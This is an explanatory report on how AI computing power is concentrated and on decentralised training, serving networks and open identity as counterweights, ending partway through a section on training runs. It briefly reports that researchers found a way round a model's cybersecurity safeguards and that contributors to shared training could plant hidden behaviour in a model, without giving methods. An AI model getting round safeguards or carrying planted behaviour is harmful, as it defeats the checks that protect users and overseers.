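# Decentralised computing networks and open identity as counterweights to concentrated AI power

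## What is concentrated in AI, and what do decentralised networks and open identity propose?

Decentralised computing networks for artificial intelligence (AI) join computers with many separate owners, so that people can train or run AI models without depending on one company's data centres. Open identity systems let people hold their own digital credentials under public standards, so that no single platform controls their identity or decides whether they may take part. Supporters present both as counterweights to the handful of companies that own most of the world's AI computing power and run the most widely used AI services. The two are connected in practice because a network open to strangers needs some way to tell whether its accounts belong to many people or to one person.

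An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights. The program predicts a piece of data, such as the next word of a text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this across an enormous body of material. Inference, also called serving, means running the finished model to answer requests. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the leading families of models, keep their best weights private and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights.

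Training and inference consist mostly of multiplication, and AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company Nvidia is its main designer. A data centre houses thousands of these chips and supplies the electricity, cooling and fast cabling they need.

Many of the proposed alternatives rely on a blockchain, a record of transactions with no single administrator. Many computers hold identical copies of the record and update them by common rules. A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain. A network can pay tokens to people who contribute machines, and token holders can often vote on the network's rules.

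### Who owns the machines, and who uses them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

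These shares are based on computing power measured in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak 8-bit processing speed by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 processors, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these rated speeds.

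AI companies can use chips they don't own. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon. The table below compares chip ownership with chip use at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. The usage figures are median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and some have wide margins. For example, Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

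| Company | Owns | Its leading AI lab uses |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 1.6 million (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | no estimate |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | no estimate |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 1.0 million (Meta Superintelligence Labs) |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | rents most of it out |
| SpaceX | most of what it uses | 0.6 million (SpaceXAI) |
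| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts these five labs' combined share of the world's AI computing power at less than half. Smaller developers, recommendation systems and models for biology or video use much of the rest. This is only mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to build a rival network, because most of the remainder belongs to the same five owners and is already in use. The remainder may also shrink. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% and their computing power grew a third faster than the industry's, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

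Even fewer organisations can train a frontier model, one among the most capable of its time. In his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 439*, Jack Clark (2026) put the number at about five companies, perhaps ten in the coming years, with no academic, government or independent group among them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this is an insider's estimate. The user account is the last link in the chain. OpenAI serves around one billion people, and anyone who wants to use its private models must get access from the company or from a cloud company that hosts them.

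### Four kinds of power

Discussions of "concentrated AI power" tend to combine four kinds of power that different remedies would affect differently. The first is the power to make leading models, which depends on chips, money and skilled staff. The second is the power to cut off a particular user's access to a model, which can be held by the developer, the cloud company that rents out the machines, or a government with authority over either. The third, which is less visible, is the power to set terms, including the price, what happens to users' data, and which uses the provider permits. The fourth is the power to decide who can participate, through rules about who may open an account, contribute a machine, receive payment or vote.

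An organisation that holds one of these powers does not always hold the others. Anthropic can make leading models, but it rents nearly all of its machines, and the companies that own them could in principle cut it off. A company that publishes its models' weights may have great power to make models but give up most of its power to withdraw them. A blockchain network could run on thousands of independent machines while a few people still decide whose work earns a reward.

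### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to a notice that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Fable 5 was the public model and Mythos 5 its restricted counterpart. Three days later, a US government directive under export-control law barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both for every customer. It had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

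The two sides disagreed about whether the order was justified. The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon, which rents computing power to Anthropic, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. It also quotes an anonymous White House official, who described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

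The government could cut off access through a single company, which had to obey within hours and could reach every user at once. Under the settlement's new terms, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic had already required at launch that it keep Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards. On 12 June the government used nationality to decide who could participate, and afterwards it confined Mythos 5 to approved American organisations.

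On 26 June, OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. A broad release had to wait until the administration approved one in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime without a statute, but grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The administration's framework for reviewing new models was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things nobody outside could establish.

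A company can also restrict access without a government order. Anthropic decided to withhold some of Mythos's capabilities from outsiders. In response, *A Fable about the future of power*, a commentary in the AI newsletter Transformer, described the choice of who gets access to frontier models as "a new form of power". The commentary accepts that Anthropic's motives might be good but objects that nobody had settled who should make such choices. It does not treat government control as an obvious solution.

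After the shutdown, businesses and governments stepped up their search for AI that no other party could switch off. An open letter in favour of open-weight models, which Willison (2026) quoted in August, warned that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. But the shutdown is weaker evidence for decentralised computing than it first appears, because Anthropic had not published the weights of either model, so no network of independent machines could have kept them running. Published weights would have survived the order on any computer that already held a copy. An open identity credential that proved nationality in seconds could have kept American users connected, but it would also have made it easier to exclude everyone else.

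### Centralised, distributed and decentralised training

One company can fully control a training run that is spread across several locations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) classifies training runs by how many parties contribute computing power and how many locations house it.

| | One place | Many places |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised: Grok 3, from xAI | Distributed: GPT-4.5, from OpenAI |
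| Many parties | No known example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect |

In distributed training, one owner coordinates several distant data centres, usually because no single site can supply enough electricity. In 2025 the largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 American households use. In decentralised training, many parties contribute machines over the internet, and in its pure form no central body coordinates them.

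No system had reached that pure form when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and their two axes do not capture what was missing. Kryś and colleagues describe two ways a run can stay centralised even when its machines are scattered. All the copies of the model may synchronise through a single server, or one organisation may assign tasks to the machines and monitor them. INTELLECT-1 belongs in the decentralised corner of the table because of who supplied the hardware and where it stood. That placement does not reflect who directed the run, which may matter more for the distribution of power.

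The distinction also matters because the same technical advances help both camps. Methods that let distant machines exchange far less data, often by a factor of 500, help volunteers train over home connections. They also help a large cloud company link its own data centres and escape the limits of a local power grid. Kryś and colleagues expect this to reinforce the leaders' dominance, since those companies can adopt any useful method that the decentralised projects invent. Some advocates blur the distinction. An essay in the online magazine Fair Observer, *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), counts Google DeepMind's in-house work on "decentralization technologies" as a sign that the outsiders are winning. If Google is linking its own sites, that is distributed training, and it maintains or increases Google's power.

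### Four families of proposal

Pooled training is meant to spread the power to make models. Participants lend machines to a common run, and in most projects anyone may download the resulting model. By mid-2025 the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of about 10 billion parameters (weights) on GPUs on different continents. The number of contributors can still be small. An April 2025 issue of Import AI, Clark's newsletter, counted 18 for Prime Intellect's next run, INTELLECT-2. Fair Observer's essay reports a 72-billion-parameter model trained on independently owned computers in 2026.

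Markets for rented chips are more modest. They match people who own spare AI chips with customers, who decide what to run. These markets could lower prices and give small developers an alternative if a large cloud company refused their business. They do not produce a shared model, and the chips may still be in ordinary commercial data centres.

In decentralised serving, independent operators run models with public weights and charge a fee to answer users' requests. This mainly addresses the powers to cut off access and to set terms, because a user turned away by one operator can try another. One example is Chutes, a service within Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in a token called TAO. According to the German cryptocurrency publication BTC-ECHO, the asset manager Grayscale ranked Chutes first among the providers on OpenRouter early in 2026. OpenRouter is a service that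 passes users' requests to competing providers.

Open identity addresses the power to decide who is recognised as a participant. Under public standards, an issuer such as a government or university gives a person a digital credential to keep, and any service can check it without going through a platform's login. Related systems offer proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real, unique person, ideally without revealing who that person is. These systems do not supply computing power, but they could let a network give each person one vote or one share. At present, influence usually depends on how many machines or tokens a participant holds.

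### The argument for decentralisation

Clark called decentralised training "a political technology that will alter the politics of compute at the frontier". The reasoning is that universities, governments and other groups cannot afford a frontier run alone, but could pool their machines and gain a say they now lack. Rudolf Laine and Luke Drago warn that individuals and whole nations risk losing economic and political influence as AI advances. According to Kryś and colleagues, Laine and Drago hold that avoiding this requires spreading capabilities widely instead of depending on central providers. Kryś and colleagues add that cheap, collectively owned models could be one answer, though they take no side on whether decentralising AI is good overall.

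Some of the people who make this case stand to profit from it. By mid-2025 investors had put about $145 million into the most prominent start-ups, of which Nous Research ($50 million) and Gensyn ($43 million) had raised the most. BTC-ECHO turned Clark's phrase into a long-term reason to hold TAO tokens, then worth about $2.8 billion in total, and told readers who expected the networks to catch up that the token was an excellent opportunity. Clark has a stake in a company that these networks would compete against, so his interest in them carries some weight and his doubts call for some caution.

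The case for decentralisation depends on a series of claims, each of which can be tested against evidence. The first is that concentration does harm that competition among the existing companies cannot cure. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a position paper by Singh, Lu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab, points to large stores of sensitive data that attract intruders, a few executives who make deployment decisions for the whole world, disputes over payment for training data, and platforms that lock users in. Several of these complaints are more about the terms on which companies use data and provide services than about who produces the AI. Privacy law or a right to move one's data might address them without a new network.

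Decentralised networks also need enough suitable hardware from independent owners. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, gathered about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, so people will lend machines to a cause they like. Training a large model is much harder to divide among machines than protein simulation, and Kryś and colleagues caution against using Folding@home's total to estimate the capacity available for training.

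The resulting models also have to be good enough to matter. Clark, drawing on an analysis by Epoch AI, reported that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the computing power of a frontier run, but were growing twentyfold a year against fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. Fair Observer's essay concludes from the same rates that decentralised runs will catch up and only the timing is uncertain. Clark concluded that they will probably never match the frontier, because closing the last part of the gap would take so many machines. Fast growth from a very small base is weak evidence that anyone could supply them.

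Strangers must also be able to trust one another's work, and somebody must pay for it. Singh and colleagues list ways a participant could cheat, from planting hidden behaviour in the shared model to benefiting from it without contributing. They note that the older volunteer projects lacked strong ways to check results and reward effort. The Fair Observer essay proposes paying contributors directly, through systems built on cryptocurrency. Such payments can continue indefinitely if the money comes from customers who use a valuable service, but if they depend on a rising token price, they last only as long as new buyers arrive.

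Even a network that clears those hurdles could concentrate power again. Singh and colleagues want coordination without a coordinator because, they argue, any central organiser would control who gets in and who benefits. Yet to keep out bad actors, they propose that "super-nodes", participants with unusually large resources, enforce the rules. They argue that the network can still be decentralised. One could test that by looking at who runs the super-nodes, how they got the position, and whether ordinary members can remove them. Open identity raises the same difficulty at an earlier stage, because somebody has to issue the credentials.

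The last claim is that success in all this would shift power outside the network. Alex Chalmers denies this in an essay for the Cosmos Institute that Belshaw quotes at length in *The concentration of power in AI labs*. Chalmers argues that community-run alternatives will never match the leading labs, and that a better check would come from professional bodies, universities and open-source communities that govern how people use AI in their own fields. Chalmers concedes that this would not loosen the labs' control over making the most powerful models. Clark's position requires less of the networks than Chalmers assumes. If the networks keep publishing their models' weights, even a model that trails the frontier gives people something its makers cannot take back, and it becomes more valuable as it gets closer to the frontier.

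## How can a model be trained on computers joined only by the internet?

In ordinary training, chips exchange huge amounts of data every time they adjust the model's weights. Home internet connections are thousands of times too slow for this. Developers of decentralised training have therefore looked for ways to synchronise machines less often, send less data each time, send it while the machines keep computing, and split one model among many machines. They have also turned to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that needs much less communication. Each method sacrifices some computing power, model quality or flexibility.

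### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to train on many machines is data parallelism. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. It uses its copy's errors to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the error. The machines average their gradients, apply the same adjustment and start the next step with identical copies.

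Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s). The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion word pieces, the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With 63 million word pieces per step, that makes about 235,000 steps. Each gradient value takes 32 bits and has to travel up the line once and down once, so every step moves

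$$2 \times 671\ \text{billion} \times 32\ \text{bits} \approx 43\ \text{trillion bits}.$$

At 60 Mbit/s this takes about 8 days, so 235,000 such steps would take about 5,000 years. If each synchronisation had to finish within ten minutes, a model trained over the same connection could have at most about 600 million parameters.

Data centres are built to avoid this delay. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second and separate servers exchange tens, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the start-up Pluralis Research. Signals take a few microseconds to arrive, compared with tens or hundreds of milliseconds over the internet.

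Data parallelism also makes every machine wait for the slowest one, because no step can finish until all the gradients arrive. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 GPUs, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Meta could replace a faulty machine with a spare, but a network of volunteers has to cope with people who switch their machines off without warning.

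### Synchronising less often

Most of today's methods for training separate copies over slow links build on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it at Google DeepMind from federated averaging, an older technique for training one model on data that stays in many places. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every node starts the round with the same weights, *θ*.
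2. Each node trains its own copy for *H* "inner" steps without contacting the others.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference is its outer gradient.
4. The nodes average their outer gradients and use the result to take one "outer" step, which gives everyone the weights for the next round.

With *M* nodes, the calculation at the end of a round is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m), \qquad \theta_{\text{next}} = \text{OuterOpt}(\theta, \Delta).$$

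If the outer step only subtracted *Δ* from *θ*, the result would be the plain average of all the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one and produces clearly better models.

In the main test, eight nodes trained a model of 150 million parameters and synchronised every 500 steps, which cut communication by a factor of 500. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computing power. A lower score means better prediction of text. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when the nodes synchronised every 1,000 steps than when they synchronised every 50. The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters.

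Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, extended the tests to models with 10 billion parameters. The table shows how much DiLoCo changed the final loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, compared with ordinary data parallelism.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
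| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | no figure |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and two copies eventually do slightly better than ordinary training. But the trend may not hold with more copies. Charles and colleagues fitted curves to models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. The curves predict that four copies should overtake ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters. In the actual runs, four copies were still 0.18% behind at 4 billion and 0.29% behind at 10 billion.

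Undoing even a small rise in loss takes a lot of computing power. On the same curves, doubling both a model's size and its training text takes four times the computing power and lowers the loss by only about 6%. Epoch AI interprets the results to mean that going from one DiLoCo node to eight is like dividing the computing power by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in nodes divides it by another 1.5, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computing power as a data centre to train an equally good model. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results implies somewhat larger factors, about 1.6 at eight nodes and nearly 9 at 10,000.

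Both figures for 10,000 nodes are rough guesses, because they extrapolate from tests with at most eight copies. Other evidence also suggests that extra copies bring diminishing returns. In the 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues increased the number of nodes from 16 to 64 while each did the same amount of work. When the nodes held different kinds of text, quadrupling the computing power left perplexity almost unchanged, at 14.91 with 16 nodes and 14.96 with 64. The penalty depends on the number of separate copies, so twenty data centres that each train one copy would face a much smaller penalty than 10,000 home computers doing the same, even if both networks had the same total computing power.

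Synchronising less often is also not enough by itself for home connections. Charles and colleagues simulated the connection speed, in gigabits per second (Gbit/s), that would keep chips computing at least half the time:

| Model | Synchronise every step | Every 100 steps | Every 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 105 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 127 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 324 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

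Even the lowest bandwidth figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 28 times the speed of a 60 Mbit/s line, and at that bandwidth the chips would be idle half the time. Keeping them busy 95% of the time would take 28 Gbit/s.

### Sending less

Nodes can also make each message smaller. Quantisation rounds every value so that it takes fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits per value instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the values, usually the largest. Both methods distort the update, so developers often add error feedback, in which each node records what it failed to send and adds it to its next update. Small changes to a weight that go in the same direction every round then add up until they are large enough to send.

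SparseLoCo combines all three methods with DiLoCo's rounds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a model of 72 billion parameters over the internet. In each round, node *r* trains its copy from the shared weights *θ* to its own weights *θ*<sub>r</sub>, and then calculates

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_r &= \theta - \theta_r \\
\hat{\Delta}_r &= Q\big(\text{Top-}k(\beta e_r + \Delta_r)\big) \\
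e_r^{\text{next}} &= \beta e_r + \Delta_r - \hat{\Delta}_r
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *e*<sub>r</sub> is the backlog of changes that the node has not yet sent. Each round multiplies it by *β*, which was 0.95 for Covenant-72B, so that old changes gradually fade. The node adds its latest change to the backlog, and Top-*k* picks out the *k* largest values. *Q* rounds them to 2 bits each. The node sends the result and keeps whatever is left over as its new backlog. With *R* contributors, every node then updates its weights in the same way:

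$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\hat{\Delta}_r$$

The number *α* sets the size of the outer step. It was 1 for most of the run, and the team lowered it to 0.65 when progress stalled near the end.

To find how much this saves, start with one block of 4,096 values. SparseLoCo sends the 64 largest. Each takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to say where in the block it belongs, since 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. One block therefore takes

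$$64 \times (2 + 12) = 896\ \text{bits}, \qquad \frac{896}{4{,}096} \approx 0.22\ \text{bits per parameter}.$$

That is about 146 times less than 32 bits. The nodes also synchronised only every 30 steps, so each one uploaded about 4,400 times less than if it had sent 32-bit values at every step. Most of the remaining traffic is positions. A perfect code would need only 7.36 bits per position and would raise the compression to about 219 times, but Lidin and colleagues found that the encoding took too much extra work.

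Downloads benefit much less, because every node has to download the contributions of all the others. For a 72-billion-parameter model, each contribution is about 2 gigabytes. With 20 contributors, the maximum in this run, each node downloads nearly 40 gigabytes per round. The total grows as more contributors join.

Lidin and colleagues report that the nodes computed for 20 minutes per round and communicated for about 70 seconds, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. They give connection speeds of at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, but these do not fit the reported times. At those speeds, a 2-gigabyte upload would take more than two minutes and the downloads about ten. The times would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times as fast. In that case, the run needed connections that few homes have.

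The effect of compression on quality is known only for smaller models. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo, reports that a 2-billion-parameter model trained by 16 nodes did better with SparseLoCo than with DiLoCo, even though SparseLoCo sent only 6.25% of the values. Covenant-72B's nodes sent 1.6%, and nobody trained a second 72-billion-parameter model on the same data with full communication for comparison.

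### Sending while computing

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because all the nodes stop at the end of each round and exchange a full set of values at once. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments that synchronise at different times. With two fragments and 100 steps per round, one fragment synchronises at steps 100 and 200, and the other at steps 150 and 250.

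The nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later, each node blends it with its own newer version. The nodes send each value in 4 bits. In simulations, this method kept chips busy 95% of the time with connections of 1 to 5 Gbit/s, for models of 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The main training experiments used only two copies of the model, so they are weak evidence about large networks.

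DiLoCo also needs about two-thirds more memory than ordinary data parallelism, because each node stores the shared weights and the outer momentum alongside its working copy. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in the computer's main memory and load one fragment at a time onto the GPUs. For a model of 100 billion parameters, this cuts the extra GPU memory needed to about 2%.

Overlapping helps less when connections are very slow, because a node can train for only about five steps on outdated weights before quality suffers. INTELLECT-1's nodes took 38 minutes for 100 steps, so five steps lasted just under two minutes, while synchronisation took more than eight. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports negligible gains from overlap alone at low connection speeds. In its tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a five-step overlap without fragments also made training unstable, and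 the model began to get worse after 500 to 900 steps. Dividing the model into fragments therefore seems essential to making overlap work.

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all the copies to advance together. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes that requirement. Each group of machines works at its own pace and sends fragments to a central synchroniser, which goes ahead once a minimum number of groups have sent theirs. The synchroniser waits briefly for slower groups if there is time to spare, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text since the last update.

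The Google team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips split into 16 independent groups, the system spent 86% of its time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single group that could drop failed chips and carry on. The central synchroniser suits a company that links its own data centres better than a network of strangers, who would all depend on whoever ran the synchroniser.

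Epoch AI estimated that the newer methods could let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times as large. Sending only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each instead of 8, would cut traffic eightfold. If the training text grew in proportion to the model, the run would use about 64 times as much computing power. Overlapping communication with computation could double the model's size again. Epoch AI concludes that connection speed is unlikely to limit decentralised training soon, but cautions that many of the methods have not been tested at large scale or in combination, so some may fail.

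### Splitting the model among machines

All of these methods assume that each node can hold a complete copy of the model. Covenant-72B's participants each needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, expensive data-centre GPUs. Pipeline parallelism lets smaller machines take part. A language model is a stack of layers, and each machine holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The machine receives numbers called activations from the previous stage, runs its own layers and passes new activations to the next. Gradients then travel back through the stages.

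*SWARM Parallelism* (2023) adapted this approach to unreliable machines with slow connections. It also described a "square-cube law" of distributed training. Doubling a layer's width, which is the number of values it outputs for each word piece, roughly doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computing inside the layer. Larger models therefore spend more time computing for every bit they send, so a slow connection holds them back less. Some of the larger models in the tests ran at full efficiency on connections of a few hundred Mbit/s.

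This advantage depends on chip speed staying the same, because a faster chip needs its next input sooner. A larger model may also need more stages, each of which adds a delay. And the law covers only traffic between layers, not the averaging of complete copies. In the simulations by Charles and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 needed faster connections than the smaller Llama 3. DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its weights for each word piece, so it does relatively little computing for its size, but its copies still have to synchronise all the weights.

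Activations are still too large to send uncompressed. When Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, one passage of text produced 4,096 × 5,120 values at every boundary between stages. At 32 bits each, those values total 671 megabits and take more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbit/s. A contributor's GPU typically needed less than 0.3 seconds to process the passage.

Compressing activations is also harder than compressing gradients, because an error in the activations passes into the next layer and can grow from there. Errors in the gradients can partly cancel out when gradients from many copies of the model are averaged. *Subspace Networks* (2025), also from Pluralis Research, avoids the problem by confining the outputs of all the layers to the same small subspace of possible values before they are added to a running total.

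The idea resembles describing a point on a sheet of paper. The paper exists in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Likewise, a stage can send about 51 coordinates per word piece instead of 5,120 values, and the next stage can recover the original exactly. If the columns of a matrix *U* define the subspace and *X* is the set of activations, the stage sends

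$$(X - X_{\text{fixed}})\,U,$$

where *X*<sub>fixed</sub> is a component that both stages already know. This makes the message about 100 times smaller. *Subspace Networks* reports that models with billions of parameters, trained over connections as slow as 80 Mbit/s, learned as well as in a data centre with 100 Gbit/s links.

*Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) criticises the original method as intrusive because it forces weights into a common subspace and needs a modified training algorithm. The paper proposes letting the model learn a compact representation during training instead. Avraham and colleagues removed the need for a special algorithm by writing each restricted weight matrix as a smaller trainable matrix multiplied by the fixed *U*. The restriction still leaves Pluralis-8B with about 8.6 billion trainable weights, compared with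 12 billion in an unrestricted version.

Several machines hold copies of each stage, so those copies also have to stay in agreement. Pluralis-8B's machines averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, choosing a different 5% each time, so every weight was averaged within 400 steps. The averaging ran in the background, so a machine's weights had changed by the time a result arrived. The machine therefore added the correction to its current weights instead of overwriting them.

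The system processed about 63% as much text per unit of rated computing power as a data centre with H100 chips, and the model's loss ended up close to that of a centralised comparison run. That run used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression reduced quality.

With the traffic compressed, delay became a bigger problem than connection speed. Above the minimum of 200 Mbit/s, faster connections did not help contributors do more work. Contributors with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, partly because they tended to have weaker GPUs.

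A more radical option is to give each part of the model its own training goal, so that no gradients need to pass between parts. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) came close to matching ordinary training this way, but only with small models that predict text one byte at a time.

### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. In the reinforcement learning that often follows, the model attempts many problems and a program scores its answers. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Machines can generate answers independently, and the text they send back is tiny compared with a set of gradients.

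Generating answers also takes up most of the machines' time. The model writes one word piece at a time, and the GPU spends much of that time fetching weights from memory, so writing an answer is slow even though it takes fewer calculations than learning from it. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect used separate machines to generate answers, check where they came from, and update the weights. It discarded answers that gave the model nothing to learn from, which increased the share of work spent on generation. According to Epoch AI, the generating machines used four times as much computing power as the training machines.

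The new weights still have to reach every machine that generates answers. INTELLECT-2's model had 32 billion parameters, or 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Downloading that takes about 17 minutes at 500 Mbit/s and more than two hours at 60 Mbit/s. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids the wait by letting machines keep generating answers with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind. INTELLECT-2 sent the weights through a branching network of servers while generation and training continued, and Prime Intellect says this left no communication overhead. That is true only while downloads keep pace with training. On slower connections, machines fall further behind, and the model learns from answers that its current version might no longer give.

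Reinforcement learning also needs a capable model to start from. INTELLECT-2 began with QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A network that could do only reinforcement learning would still depend on someone else to pre-train a strong model and publish its weights.

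## What have the largest decentralised training runs produced?

Decentralised runs had produced several working language models by mid-2026. The largest with published training figures, Covenant-72B, scores about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Training Covenant-72B took roughly a thousandth of the computing power of a leading company's largest runs, and at most 20 participants contributed at any one time.

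Earlier runs were far smaller. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one in which volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a job that would have taken a standard eight-GPU server more than three months, so together they did the work of just over four such servers.

### How large the runs were

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For models like these, a good approximation is

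$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{word pieces of training text}.$$

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each word piece. The model uses about two to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and calculating the gradients takes about four more. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion word pieces, so its training took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations (FLOP).

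| Run | Date | Parameters | Word pieces | Estimated FLOP | Participants and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | up to 14 approved nodes, 112 H100s |
| Consilience 40B (first run) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | approved nodes |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | reinforcement learning only | formula does not apply | more than 800 nodes |
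| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | open to all; up to 20 nodes per round, each with at least 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | open to all; about 60 outside nodes at a time with one GPU each, plus 44 run by the company |

The formula doesn't count every arithmetic operation. Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for Pluralis-8B, about a fifth more than the formula's estimate.

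Even Covenant-72B's training run was small by the standards of a modern data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can do about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> useful training operations per second. At that speed, the site could do all the computation used to train Covenant-72B in 27 minutes.

From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, computing power rose eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year. That is only about as fast as the frontier is growing, and much slower than the twentyfold annual growth Epoch AI found for decentralised runs since 2020. Two runs are a poor basis for a trend, but nobody has kept up the twentyfold pace since INTELLECT-1.

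### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B

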